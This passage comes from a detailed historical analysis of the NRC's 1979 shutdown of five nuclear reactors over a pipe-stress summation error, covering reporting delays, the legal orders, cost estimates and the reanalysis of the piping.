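| 26 October to 6 December | 41 | Stone and Webster prepared the full report, and Duquesne Light first withdrew and then revised its warning |
| 6 to 22 December | 16 | The inspector studied the report, visited the site and consulted Denton's office |
| 22 December to 18 January | 27 | The regional office put its concerns to headquarters, at the end of this period |
| 18 January to 1 March | 42 | Headquarters moved the question between offices and assigned engineers |
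| 1 to 8 March | 7 | Stone and Webster arranged to bring a run to Bethesda |

Just over half of the time, 69 days, passed inside the NRC after its staff had agreed that there might be a problem. Only a week is directly due to Stone and Webster's refusal to send the run. The refusal could have caused a longer delay indirectly, because an engineer with the runs in November might have settled the question then. But the staff might have asked for them much sooner if they had suspected the program itself.

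The delay mattered beyond Beaver Valley because Stone and Webster had used the same subroutine at four other reactors. Virginia Electric and Power, which owned Surry, received notice of the problem on 9 March, according to an index of its event reports in a records request from Cohen & Grigsby (1999), a Pittsburgh law firm. The power company later reported that the pipe analyses at Surry had also used wrong valve weights.

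### The inspection into late reporting

Dingell had questioned whether Stone and Webster found and reported the error promptly enough. Hendrie answered on 27 June that for some time the error, or at least its significance, had not been evident. But the length of the delay had troubled the commission, and in May the Office of Inspection and Enforcement had carried out a special inspection into a possible violation of 10 CFR Part 21. It requires companies that own, build or supply nuclear plants to notify the NRC promptly of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Hendrie promised to send Dingell the inspectors' report when it was available.

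It is unclear what the inspectors concluded. The NRC did not mention the inspection when it answered Hart's question about delays, although it was still updating those answers in October. Any finding would have depended on when Stone and Webster recognised the method as a defect. The December report, which Duquesne Light based on information from the firm, is good evidence that the firm knew by then that its two programs added forces differently. It is much weaker evidence that the firm knew the older method could seriously understate the loads, because Duquesne Light defended that method in the report.

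The NRC did publish the results of a quality-assurance inspection at Stone and Webster's Boston offices on 7–11 May, which may have been a separate visit. In the covering letter, the NRC stated that the firm had failed to meet some of its requirements, but the faults were mostly in record-keeping. The *Notice of Deviation* lists five documents missing from the firm's duplicate archive, including one on earthquake analysis with SHOCK 3, the corrected subroutine. The inspector also doubted whether Stone and Webster required its suppliers to find the causes of serious problems quickly enough. He reported nothing about how quickly Stone and Webster had disclosed the error in SHOCK 2.

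Questions about Stone and Webster's reporting continued into 1980. In June, inspectors in Boston examined faults that a wider check of piping had found at Surry, and they had doubts about how promptly the firm had evaluated and reported them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carried out a further inspection to determine whether one of these faults, in a pipe of the reactor purification system, should have been reported under Part 21.

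## From discovery to decision, 8 to 13 March 1979

The NRC ordered the shutdowns five days after learning of the summation error, with a weekend in between. Its staff had planned for something much smaller. Wigginton, a project manager in Denton's office, noted in *Conference Call to Stone and Webster and Duquesne Light Company* (1979) that the 8 March meeting could continue the next day if necessary.

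### Day by day

On Thursday 8 March, the NRC staff learned how PIPESTRESS added its loads, and managers from the NRC, Duquesne Light and Stone and Webster met the same day. The NRC asked Stone and Webster to identify the affected systems and plants, say what shortfalls it expected, and do whatever reanalysis was needed to confirm that Beaver Valley was safe to run. The firm had no definite answers yet. According to the NRC's abnormal-occurrence notice, it had analysed only three of the plant's piping systems with NUPIPE, its newer program. From those results, the staff expected to find excessive stress mainly in the supports, although the calculated stresses in the pipes had also risen significantly.

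On Friday Stone and Webster identified the other four reactors with the same problem, and the NRC telephoned their owners and told its chairman, Hendrie. Three NRC reviewers left for Stone and Webster's offices in Boston, and Duquesne Light sent eight of its people to speed up the work. With the agreement of its Offsite Safety Review Committee, the company put Beaver Valley into hot standby for the weekend while it waited for more results.

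Stone and Webster devoted its computer entirely to the stress calculations on Saturday and extended its staff's working hours. An NRC assistant director went to Boston to take charge of the review. NRC staff in Bethesda worked through the agency's options and began drafting documents so that it could act as soon as the results justified it. They also asked the companies that had supplied the reactors whether any other piping program of the period added earthquake loads algebraically. The replies evidently reassured the staff, who still believed on Tuesday that only five reactors had the problem. The agency discovered within weeks that the replies were incomplete.

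The early results on Sunday were worse than expected, showing stresses over the limit in the pipes as well as the supports. A support can bend or break without damaging its pipe, but an overstressed pipe may crack and lose water. The NRC called the utilities' top managers to make sure they were all looking for weak points and having their safety systems reanalysed.

On Monday the reviewers in Boston confirmed that the pipe stresses exceeded the limits and were unacceptable. The NRC arranged to brief the commissioners and warned all the licensees that a decision was coming. On Tuesday 13 March Denton proposed the shutdowns and the commissioners agreed.

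Duquesne Light's review committee looked at Stone and Webster's figures and recommended cold shutdown, and the company gave the order before the NRC reached its final decision, according to the NRC's chronology. So the owner of the one plant with new results drew the same conclusion from them as the regulator did. This is only modest support for Denton's judgement, because the company knew an NRC decision was imminent and may have anticipated it.

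### How much the staff knew on 13 March

All of the staff's new stress figures came from Beaver Valley, where most of the piping had yet to be reanalyzed by computer. The amount of work remaining became clear only in the following weeks. Kenneke, who headed the NRC's Office of Policy Evaluation, told the commissioners on 12 April that the five reactors needed more than 200 computer runs. Duquesne Light had found 69 piping systems at Beaver Valley that depended on the faulty method. FitzPatrick's owner counted 95 analyses to redo and had finished 14 by the end of March. Surry had 48, a figure that later rose, and Maine Yankee had five.

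In its notices about the weekend's results, the NRC reported "several instances" of excessive pipe stress at Beaver Valley, and that a few systems would exceed their limits even in the operating basis earthquake, the smaller of the two design earthquakes. It did not publish a count or say by how much the stresses were too high.

The sample was also not random. The three systems that Stone and Webster had finished by 8 March came from its work on the safety injection lines, which were already under suspicion. Over the weekend the reviewers concentrated on piping systems "of principal potential concern". This was a sensible way to look for danger quickly, but a high rate of overstress among the pipes of most concern is weak evidence about the rest.

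The staff relied on inference for the other four reactors. Stone and Webster told them that it had used the same revision of the same program at Surry as at Beaver Valley, so they could expect a similar problem there. Denton worded his orders differently to reflect this. In the NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley, he wrote that the potential for serious effects in an earthquake "is" widespread enough that the backup systems might not provide their intended protection, while in the orders for Surry he wrote that it "could be". Ten days later, the NRC told other reactor owners that it had thought it "prudent to assume" a potential for reduced margins until the reanalysis was complete.

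The plants' use of the same program was good evidence that they shared the error, but not that their pipes were equally weak, because the error's effect varied so much from pipe to pipe. The inference from the program to weak pipes was weakest for Maine Yankee. The staff at first thought that Stone and Webster had used the program extensively there, but the firm had used it to analyse only 19 lines, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answers to Senator Hart. By mid-April the plant's owner had reanalysed all 19 and reported that none needed modification.

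### Denton's argument

Denton gave his reasons in the orders, in his letters and in testimony to Congress. Put together, they make an argument with five steps:

1. Much of Beaver Valley's safety piping no longer had a valid earthquake analysis, and the first corrected results were over the limits.
2. Stone and Webster had used the same program at the other four reactors, so similar results were likely there.
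3. Some of the affected pipes held the reactor's coolant, and others belonged to the systems that would have to cope if the coolant escaped.
4. A single earthquake would shake all of these pipes together, and an earthquake strong enough to overstress some of them might well occur during the plants' working lives.
5. Nobody could therefore count on the backup systems, and the reactors had to stop until new analyses, and any repairs, restored confidence in them.

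The staff also worried that an earthquake could damage pumps and valves attached to the overloaded pipes. Even if no coolant escaped, they were unsure whether the systems for cooling the core over the following days and weeks would survive.

The fourth step was persuasive largely because the pipes would be overstressed even in the smaller earthquake. If they exceeded their limits only in the design basis earthquake, Denton would have been guarding against a very rare event. In his letter to the Maine businessman, which the NRC released, he described earthquakes that "could reasonably be expected" in the plants' lifetimes. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission reply, otherwise almost identical, uses the more cautious phrase "might occur".

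But the code's limit was stricter for the smaller earthquake. For the Beaver Valley feedwater pipe, it was 18,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 27,000 for the larger earthquake. A stress of 20,000 would therefore have exceeded the limit for the smaller earthquake but not for the larger one. A pipe that exceeded the limit in the smaller earthquake had lost some of its required margin, but would not necessarily break.

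### From "not shown to be safe" to "must stop now"

The first four steps establish that nobody had shown the reactors to be safe in an earthquake. To conclude that the reactors had to shut down within 48 hours, Denton also had to believe that running them during the reanalysis was too dangerous. He expected the shutdowns to last "probably for a month or more", according to the Fort Myers News-Press, so the alternative was to run the plants for about that long while Stone and Webster finished the reanalysis.

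Nobody at the NRC had estimated the risk of letting the reactors run in the interim. A month later Kenneke reported that neither the staff nor the utilities were weighing that risk against the cost of staying shut. He said this was partly because the effects of a severe earthquake were extremely difficult to predict. The likelihood of an earthquake was easier to estimate. NRC seismologists thought that a typical eastern site would experience its operating basis earthquake every 200 to 400 years, so the chance in any one month was well below one in a thousand. The reactors had also run for years with the same pipes, which were no weaker after the error was discovered.

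Denton himself supplied the best reasons for thinking that the pipes would hold. On 21 March, eight days after the orders, he described to a congressional subcommittee how cautious assumptions accumulate in a nuclear plant's earthquake design:

- Steel suppliers deliver metal stronger than the specified minimum, because customers reject anything weaker.
- Pipes and beams come in standard sizes, so designers often have to choose one larger than they need.
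- A pipe that yields slightly absorbs energy. Allowing for this could reduce the calculated accelerations by as much as a third.
- The soil under Beaver Valley and Surry probably absorbed several times as much of the shaking as the original models allowed.

He said that, across the whole design process, the criteria for nuclear plants were 8 to 20 times more conservative than those for hospitals, schools and large apartment blocks exposed to the same earthquake.

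This makes it likely that most of the pipes would have survived, which is a serious objection to the urgency of the order. But Denton explained in the same testimony that designers do not usually calculate how large these reserves are, because doing so costs more than it saves. In March 1979 the staff therefore did not know whether the reserve was larger than the error. The reserve also had to cover flaws in the metal and mistakes in construction, among other things. The engineers in Boston had just found pipes over the limit in the first few systems they examined, so it was risky to assume that the reserve would be enough.

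The NRC was more patient with some other reactors that spring. Babcock and Wilcox had supplied the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island, and some of its other reactors kept running for weeks after the accident while their owners modified them. When Senator Hart asked why the agency had treated the five plants more severely, it replied that the risk from the earthquake error had seemed at least as high at the time. A repeat of Three Mile Island would need several things to go wrong in a particular order, whereas one earthquake might be enough. The agency could also reduce the risk at the Babcock and Wilcox plants right away by training operators and changing the pressures at which the reactors shut down and their relief valves opened, but it had no quick remedy for a pipe that might be too weak.

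The comparison helps Denton's case, but less than it might. Commissioner Bradford reserved judgement on those reactors until the staff had finished a wider review, which led to temporary shutdowns at all of them. Waiting may therefore have been too lenient, which would make it a poor standard for judging the other approach.

The NRC's lawyers advised that the commission had great latitude over the timing of repairs, as long as it found that the plants could run in the meantime without undue risk. It could set a deadline, wait for the next routine outage, or let the plants run through periods of peak demand. In April, Kenneke suggested that the staff might recommend restarting a plant before its reanalysis was finished, once tests of the replacement programs and a good number of completed reviews had given them enough confidence. Under this approach, a reactor could run without complete proof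 of safety, but only with more evidence than anyone had on 13 March.

That seems a fair reading of the decision. Shutting down Beaver Valley was a reasonable response to bad early results there, and its owner did the same. Denton acted on the other four reactors because they resembled Beaver Valley. A few days of calculation could have begun to test that resemblance, but he chose not to keep the reactors running in the meantime.

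### The alternatives from Stone and Webster

Stone and Webster's witnesses had proposed lower power, an earthquake watch or more staff. Hendrie rejected all three, mainly because none of them would strengthen the piping.

He judged the proposals more by whether they would prevent an accident than by whether they would make one easier to survive. He conceded that lower power would reduce the energy stored in the core. It would also reduce the decay heat that the emergency systems had to remove after a pipe broke. After running at half power, Surry 1 would have produced around 80 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown instead of 160, which would have given operators more time. But this would have helped only if some of the emergency pipes, which were the ones in doubt, still worked.

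Extra staff offered less benefit, because the operators already in the control room could shut the reactor down by hand at the first shaking, and the plant would shut down automatically if the earthquake damaged it.

Another option was hot standby, which Duquesne Light used over the weekend. Decay heat fell each day, but the pipes stayed under load. The company abandoned hot standby after four days.

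### What the commissioners knew

At first the staff told only one of the five commissioners, Hendrie, about the problem. That was on Friday 9 March, before they realised how serious it might be. They recognised its scale over the weekend and began preparing the orders, but the agency admitted to Hart that "the full Commission was not kept properly informed". It blamed the weekend and the short time between seeing the need for the orders and issuing them. By Sunday night it had contacted the owners of the affected plants at least twice. It is unclear when the other four commissioners first heard, but they may have had only a day to consider the matter. The NRC afterwards instructed its office directors to notify every commissioner promptly and individually of important developments.

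Commissioner Ahearne sent the staff a list of questions on 14 March, the day after the commissioners had agreed to the shutdowns. He asked how the shutdowns would affect each region's power supply, whether the NRC could relax its standards for any of the plants, and whether the owners could spread the repairs over weekends and routine maintenance. He also asked how much freedom the law gave the commission to let the plants run. He got the answers four weeks later, although a commissioner would normally want them before making such a decision.

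It is also unclear what the commissioners said to one another on 13 March, since the NRC's chronology records only that they concurred. Two days later they discussed how testifying about the orders might affect litigation, and in July they decided to withhold the transcript, as Chilk (1979) recorded in *Commission Determination Regarding Public Disclosure Under the Government in the Sunshine Act*. Hendrie told Congressman Dingell that the commissioners might have to rule on the same orders if a utility contested them, and that under a 1966 decision, *Pillsbury v. FTC*, a court could send a case back to an agency whose officials had discussed its merits too freely with Congress.

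Hart's subcommittee held a hearing on the order on 16 March (U.S. Senate, *Nuclear powerplant shutdowns*, 1979). Other committees also summoned the commissioners, and some congressmen called the decision "asinine" and "stupid", according to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing on Three Mile Island thirty years later.

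## The legal order, the burden of proof and the cost

Denton signed a separate order for each reactor, in nearly identical words. In the six-page order for Surry 1, Denton set out the summation error and the threat it posed to the backup safety systems. He concluded that public health and safety required the reactor to stop, and directed Virginia Electric and Power to show cause on three points:

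1. why it should not reanalyse the piping of every potentially affected safety system, with a program that did not combine loads algebraically;
2. why it should not make any modifications that the reanalysis showed to be necessary;
3. why the reactor should not stay out of operation until it had done both.

Denton made the suspension effective immediately. Without that, the company could have kept Surry 1 running while it wrote its reply. Instead, it had 48 hours from receiving the order to bring the reactor to cold shutdown, and had to keep it there until the commission ordered otherwise.

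The company had 20 days, until 2 April, to answer in writing under oath or affirmation. In the same period, the company or "any interested person", such as someone living near the plant, could request a hearing. If the company did not answer, Denton would suspend its activities under the licence without further notice.

Denton also limited any hearing to whether operation should be suspended until the reanalysis and any repairs were complete. The company could have argued that the reactor was safe enough to run in the meantime, but Denton did not list the cost to the company's customers as an issue.

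An earlier version of the covering letter, in the NRC's file, required the company to "perform analyses and/or modifications" before it could get approval to restart. The letter Denton sent instead required the company to show cause why it should not do this work. The new wording matched the legal form of the order, but the company still had to do the work before it could restart the reactor.

### The legal basis

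Denton cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and Parts 2 and 50 of the NRC's regulations (10 CFR). Part 50 governs reactor licences and includes General Design Criterion 2, the earthquake requirement. Part 2 contains the agency's rules of procedure, including those for show-cause orders.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending its licence. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Part 2 allowed the NRC to make a show-cause order effective immediately on the same grounds. Denton did not accuse any of the utilities of a wilful violation, so his power to stop the reactors before hearing from their owners depended entirely on his finding about safety.

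### Proving safety while the reactor stood idle

A show-cause order puts the burden of proof on the licensee. Because these orders took effect immediately, Virginia Electric lost money every day until it satisfied the staff. Kenneke told the commissioners in April that the licensees had pressed the staff to say what results would be acceptable. The staff held that the licensees had to prove that any analysis or repair they proposed was valid.

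This arrangement gave the owners a strong reason to work quickly, but it may also have discouraged repairs. Kenneke reported that they were interpreting the order narrowly and redoing the calculations only for the piping that Stone and Webster had originally analysed with SHOCK 2. When a stress came out too high, they did a more detailed analysis instead of committing to new hardware. They apparently feared that a design change would count as a modification of the plant and require a hearing before restart. Owners of some other plants had preferred to strengthen the supports and skip the extra analysis. If Kenneke was right about the motive, the hearing procedure discouraged the utilities from adding steel that would have made the pipes safer.

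The Power Authority of the State of New York, which owned FitzPatrick, had received the NRC's order in the same form. It answered on 30 March without requesting a hearing, and nobody else requested one. The owner had little to gain from a hearing, because the reactor would have stayed shut during the proceedings and the commissioners who had agreed to the order might have had to rule on the case. Without a hearing, no licensing board examined the evidence for shutting FitzPatrick down.

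The NRC let FitzPatrick restart before the proof was complete. In the agency's *Order* of August 1979, Roger Mattson, the acting director, found that the owner had shown cause why the suspension should not continue, the third point, although it had not finished the modifications under the second. The owner still had to analyse 381 pipe supports, and Mattson gave it 60 days after startup to do so. He thought an earthquake approaching the design basis was very unlikely in that time. In March, Denton had not accepted the low chance of an earthquake as a reason to delay the shutdown. But by August the NRC also knew that the pipes themselves met the limits and that only one of the 335 supports in the less accessible areas had a safety factor below two.

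### Whether cost could count

On the day of the orders, Denton told reporters that the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions. Two days later, the agency's lawyers sent the commissioners a memorandum on the subject. According to Kenneke's summary of it in April, the answers were "by no means clear", but the lawyers had concluded that the commission had no authority or competence to weigh broad economic factors, such as the extra oil the country would import because of the shutdowns.

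The lawyers said the commission could consider cost in two limited ways. Once it had set minimum standards that adequately protected the public, it could reject further safety measures that were expensive and added little protection. It could also consider electricity demand when it scheduled repairs, but only after finding the reactors safe enough to run in the meantime.

On 7 March, the day before the staff learned of the summation error, Commissioner Bradford asked what "adequate protection" meant. He got a full answer on 18 October, about two months after the NRC lifted the last of the orders on the operating reactors. In *Adequate Protection of the Health and Safety of the Public*, Bickwit (1979), the NRC's general counsel, found that the Atomic Energy Act does not define the phrase. He advised that the Act does not require zero risk, and that the commission had "ample room" to consider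 costs to ratepayers and the need for power, provided that safety remained paramount.

The precedents pointed in different directions. Bickwit discussed three in particular:

- In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit before the Atomic Energy Commission had resolved several safety questions. It relied on the government's concession that the agency could not consider the owner's investment when it later decided whether to let the plant run.
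- In 1968 a federal appeals court upheld a rule that nuclear plants need not be designed to withstand enemy attack. The agency had concluded that such a requirement would stifle the industry.
- In 1973 an appeal board ruled on the licence for Maine Yankee, which later became one of the five reactors. Opponents wanted the agency to weigh the plant's remaining risk against its benefits, and the board refused. It reasoned that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed".

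The 1973 ruling helped Maine Yankee's owner get a licence, because opponents could not block a plant that met the safety rules by arguing that it wasn't needed. In 1979 the same reasoning worked against the owner, because it could not use its customers' need for power as evidence that the pipes were safe.

The last footnote of Bickwit's memorandum is the part most relevant to the five reactors. He wrote that a violation need not lead to immediate shutdown unless the commission judged that the hazards of running in the meantime outweighed the effects on ratepayers and energy supply, and that the commission had never spelled out this discretion. On this view, the NRC could have compared the risk and cost of a short delay in March, but the legal advice at the time gave its staff little encouragement to do so.

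### What the shutdowns cost

The NRC's policy office made the first cost estimate two days after the orders. Kenneke (1979), in *Preliminary Assessment*, took the running cost of nuclear power as 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, coal as 1.5 cents and oil as 3 cents. Assuming the reactors would otherwise have run at full output, replacing one reactor's output would cost $12.5 million to $13.4 million a month with oil, or about $4 million with coal. If the utilities passed on the whole cost, the average household would pay an extra $3.40 a month in New England, $2.45 in Virginia and 75 cents in New York. Kenneke called the household figures very rough and noted that the utilities or Stone and Webster might bear some of the cost.

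The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later asked the utilities for their own figures and gave them to Senator Hart. The daily costs, capacity factors and oil use in the table come from its answers to him. The capacity factor is the share of its maximum output that a plant would have produced had it stayed open. Each daily cost is the price of the replacement power minus the cost of the nuclear fuel saved. The last two columns are estimates based on the number of days from the 15 March shutdown deadline until the NRC lifted each order.

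| Reactor | Net cost per day | Capacity factor | Oil per day (barrels) | Days | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | $450,000 | 95% | 28,000 | 70 | $32 million |
| Surry 1 | $340,000 | 75% | 23,000 | 160 | $54 million |
| FitzPatrick | $330,000 | 75% | 24,000 | 152 | $50 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | $160,000 | 74% | Mostly coal | About 150 | $24 million |
| **Total** | **$1.28 million** | | **75,000** | | **About $160 million** |

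The total of $160 million is approximate and in 1979 dollars. The 150 days used for Beaver Valley is a round figure for an order that the NRC lifted in August, and each ten days' difference would change the total by only $1.6 million. The total excludes Surry 2, which was already shut down, and the cost of the reanalysis and repairs. It also makes no allowance for work that would have required a shutdown anyway, such as refuelling, which Kenneke thought Duquesne Light might do during the outage.

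The price of oil is a larger uncertainty. The utilities assumed $16 to $18 a barrel, but prices rose steeply during 1979 after the Iranian revolution. The three oil-dependent plants would have needed about 9.3 million barrels over these periods, so each extra dollar per barrel would have added about $9 million. At an average of $20, the total would have been about $190 million.

Beaver Valley's replacement power came mainly from coal, but the shutdown may have increased oil use elsewhere. The Energy Department's Economic Regulatory Administration assumed that the country's coal plants were already running as much as they could. If Duquesne Light used more of their output, other regions would have less and would need to burn oil. By this reasoning, Kenneke reported, Beaver Valley's shutdown increased the country's oil use by 23,400 barrels a day. The administration's figures for the four reactors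 add up to about 92,000 barrels a day, although it assumed that they would have run at only 65 percent of capacity.

Denton had warned of possible local power shortages, but the regional forecasts for that summer suggested they were unlikely. By Kenneke's figures, each region would have spare capacity of at least 18 percent of expected demand without the five reactors. In Virginia and the Carolinas, the margin would fall to 15 percent if a new reactor, North Anna 2, was late. He had not calculated how likely unplanned breakdowns were to use up these margins. On this evidence, the shutdowns were expensive but did not threaten the power supply.

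### FitzPatrick's request and other objections

According to Kenneke, FitzPatrick's owner answered the three questions and also asked the NRC to rescind the order immediately. It argued that continued operation posed no undue risk, that the region had few earthquakes, that the shutdown was doing harm, and that boiling water reactors in Japan had performed well in earthquakes.

The evidence for the request was weak. The owner described the site as seismically inactive, but Kenneke understood that the owner was not doing any technical work to support this. That work would have taken time and might have required a detailed study of the ground at the site. Experience in Japan suggested that this type of reactor could survive an earthquake, but it was poor evidence about FitzPatrick's pipe supports. The lawyers had already advised that the commission could not weigh broad economic harm, and the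 owner had finished only a small part of its reanalysis. The NRC kept the reactor shut until August, when it had the results of the reanalysis.

Abraham Goldin, of Rockville, Maryland, made a similar case in a letter to Hendrie on 19 March, with copies to President Carter and the energy secretary. He complained that the order would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, increase oil imports and add to inflation. He accepted that the risk of an earthquake over a reactor's 40-year life might be worth protecting against, but thought it ridiculous to bet consumers' money on one happening in the next three months. He wanted the NRC to rescind the order while it assessed the hazard.

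A rough calculation gives Goldin some support. The four reactors lost a total of about 530 days, or nearly a year and a half. At the seismologists' rate of one operating basis earthquake every 200 to 400 years, the chance of one at a reactor during the lost time was between about 1 in 140 and 1 in 270. Even if every such earthquake caused an accident, the accident would have had to cost at least $22 billion to justify spending $160 million on the shutdowns. This calculation relies on hindsight about how long the shutdowns lasted, and the NRC's later estimates allowed for more frequent shaking at some sites. But it shows that the order would have been hard to justify on cost alone.

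The Atomic Energy Act did not set that test. But a reactor exposed to a hazard for three months runs less risk than one exposed for 40 years, and the NRC could have considered that part of Goldin's argument when deciding whether interim operation posed an undue risk. It would still have had to guess how strong the pipes were.

The mayor of Oswego, the city near FitzPatrick, also wrote to Hendrie in March. Denton's office replied on 4 May that the NRC was "mindful of the economic hardships" and would try to avoid unnecessary delay. A draft of the reply shows that the mayor had mistakenly named FitzPatrick's neighbour, Nine Mile Point, as the plant the NRC had closed. Nine Mile Point was shut for refuelling.

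In Congress, Dingell complained about late reporting. Hart asked about cost, including whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed for such shutdowns when it compared nuclear power with the alternatives. The NRC replied that it included them in the average time it expected reactors to lose to forced outages. It considered a capacity factor of about 60 percent reasonable for comparing nuclear plants with coal plants. At that level, the two cost about the same in the north-central states, and nuclear power was cheaper in New England.

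Writing in his newsletter much later, Jack Devanney argues that any sensible comparison of costs and benefits would have favored keeping the plants running and leaving repairs to the next planned outage. He puts the cost of the shutdowns at $350 million or more, over twice the estimate above, partly because he assumes that they raised oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day. At the rate Virginia Electric reported, the increase would have been about 150,000 barrels a day even if all five reactors had been at full power and oil had replaced all of their output. He also assumes that the pipes were in danger only in the largest earthquake on record, but the first results from Beaver Valley showed that a few systems would exceed their limits in the smaller design earthquake.

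Devanney's criticism of how the NRC treated the cost is better supported. He reports that Hendrie told a Senate hearing the shutdown would cost consumers "an arm and a leg", and that the agency had not tried to calculate the price. If this was the hearing of 16 March, Kenneke had already sent Bradford his preliminary assessment, with a copy to Hendrie. But he prepared it after the commissioners had agreed to the orders, so it played no part in their decision.

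Other members of the public approved. An index released by the NRC (2024) lists five letters praising or thanking the agency for the shutdown. At least three were written before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident could not have influenced them. Five letters are too few to show what the public thought.

### The law since 1979

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, settled much of the question about cost in 1987 in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The case concerned an NRC rule on backfitting, which means requiring changes at plants that already have permits or licences. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but allows it to do so when requiring anything more. It struck the rule down because the wording left room for considering cost in decisions about adequate protection. The NRC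 rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

The ruling is close to the lawyers' advice of March 1979 and stricter than Bickwit's broader reading that October. If Denton had made the same safety finding after 1987, the commission could not have used the price of oil as a reason to reject it. But the case concerned changes to plants, so it bears less directly on Bickwit's footnote about how quickly the NRC must act on a violation.

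In the early 1990s the NRC also changed its procedure for urgent orders. It replaced the show-cause order with a plain order under 10 CFR 2.202 and gave recipients a way to challenge an order's immediate effect. Under the rule in force when the 2025 reforms began, a licensee could ask the presiding officer to set aside immediate effect before the full hearing. The licensee had to argue that the order was based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence.

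Denton could probably have defended the Beaver Valley order under this test, because his staff had seen calculated stresses above the limits. The Surry orders would have been harder to defend, though he had more than suspicion, because the same revision of the same program had been used there. Maine Yankee's owner would have had the best chance of a successful challenge, because it could have shown how little Stone and Webster had used the program there. A quick hearing might have brought this out within days.

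In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 directed the agency to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. But an executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, and under the 1987 ruling the NRC still may not use economic benefits to justify a level of protection it would otherwise consider inadequate.

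## Reanalysis, repairs and restart

The NRC required the owners to recalculate the earthquake loads on their piping before restarting the reactors, and it first had to satisfy itself that the replacement programs were sound. The work took much longer than the agency had forecast. On 12 April, Kenneke gave the commissioners best-case restart dates of late April for Maine Yankee, mid to late May for Beaver Valley, and late May or early June for Surry and FitzPatrick. Maine Yankee got permission to restart about a month later than forecast, and the others at least two months later.

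### Testing the replacement programs

Stone and Webster relied mainly on two programs, NUPIPE and SHOCK 3, for the new calculations. NRC staff read the relevant parts of the code listings to confirm that the programs used acceptable methods. The fault in SHOCK 2 was a choice of formula, so an engineer could check for it in another program by reading the listing.

Ordinary programming errors are harder to spot that way, so the staff also set test problems. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory on Long Island, solved them with a program called EPIPE, and the licensees or their contractors solved them with their own programs. Kenneke expected this to be finished by about 20 April, but on 5 June Virginia Electric still owed the NRC one solution, for a model of a complete two-loop cooling circuit.

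Each plant also supplied one of its own piping problems and its solution, and Brookhaven recalculated the problem independently. In its answers to Senator Hart, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported acceptable agreement on the test problems and said Brookhaven had confirmed the licensees' results on their own piping problems.

These checks were good evidence that the programs calculated correctly. They could not show whether the computer models matched the installed piping, because Brookhaven relied on the licensee's description of it. At Surry 1, such mismatches led to more repairs than the summation error did.

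The programs the NRC accepted combined loads in different ways. At Maine Yankee, according to the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause*, SHOCK 3 combined the two horizontal directions by SRSS and then added the vertical response in full. For a horizontal load of +10 and a vertical load of −8, SHOCK 3 would give 18, compared with 12.8 from plain SRSS and 2 from SHOCK 2. Another program at the plant added absolute values.

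The NRC was less comfortable with SHOCK 1, an older program that Stone and Webster had also used there. It calculated only the movement parallel to each direction of shaking. Loads could not cancel each other in such a program, but it left out the load from the up-and-down movement that sideways shaking can cause in a pipe with bends. The staff accepted it only after the owner had reanalyzed certain pipes by current methods to show that the stresses originally calculated were high enough.

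### From the drawings to the hardware

Work on each pipe began with its engineering drawing. Kenneke reported in April that Stone and Webster and the licensees were putting substantial effort into checking that the computer input matched the drawings. At Surry, the engineers also checked the drawings against the pipes as installed. This was slow, but a misplaced support changes how a pipe vibrates, so even a correct program could give wrong results if its input did not match the installed pipe.

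The engineers then analyzed the pipe with the new program and compared its stresses with the code's limits. They also checked the loads on every support, on the nozzles where pipes join pumps and vessels, and on the penetrations where pipes pass through the containment wall. A support passed if each load on it was below the corresponding design load.

If a pipe exceeded its limit, the engineers usually did a more refined calculation. According to Kenneke, they could follow the loads through time, so that they no longer had to assume the worst combination of peaks, or recalculate how the ground and the building moved together. If a support carried more than its original design load, they analysed the support in more detail. They altered hardware only when these methods failed.

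At Beaver Valley, the piping in question had 1,060 supports. In the August revision of its report, Stone and Webster listed 666 as acceptable on reanalysis and eight as modified. It accepted the other 386, more than a third of the total, for a limited period of operation under less strict criteria. For some of these, it counted only the pipe's dead weight and the force of the shaking, leaving out the load that arises when an earthquake moves the pipe's anchors. For others, it rated snubbers by the load they could take once. The NRC agreed that the current engineering code allowed designers to leave out the anchor load, but the original design had included it, and many supports passed only when the engineers left it out.

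Kenneke had suggested that the licensees were leaving hardware changes until last because they feared a hearing before restart. They later altered well over a hundred supports and nobody requested a hearing, though they could not have known this in April. There was also an engineering reason to wait, because a new support stiffens the pipe and shifts load to neighbouring supports, so each change could require another round of analysis.

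### Soil-structure interaction analysis

Soil-structure interaction analysis, which calculates how the ground and a building move together, was the refinement that made the most difference. An earthquake shakes a building through the soil, but the building also pushes back on the soil as it rocks and sways. This sends waves out into the ground, carrying away energy that would otherwise shake the pipes.

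As Denton had told Congress, the original models of Beaver Valley and Surry allowed for little of this loss. They limited the soil's damping to about 10 percent of critical damping, the minimum that prevents a system from oscillating. Later studies put the true figure as high as 30 to 50 percent. The newer method treats the ground as an elastic solid extending indefinitely downwards and outwards, and calculates how much energy escapes into it. This usually lowers the floor spectrum, and so the load on every pipe attached to that floor.

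Within three weeks of the order, Virginia Electric asked to use the method at Surry, which stands on about 1,300 feet of sediment. Spencer (1979), in *Position for Resolution of NRC Order-to-Show-Cause of March 13, 1979*, pointed out that the NRC had already approved it for Surry 3 and 4, two reactors planned for the same site but never built. The NRC accepted the idea on 13 April and approved the detailed method on 25 May, on condition that the company increase the resulting earthquake forces in every pipe by 50 percent. For the smaller operating basis earthquake, NRC engineers later accepted an increase of 25 percent, which they based on reasonable variations in soil properties.

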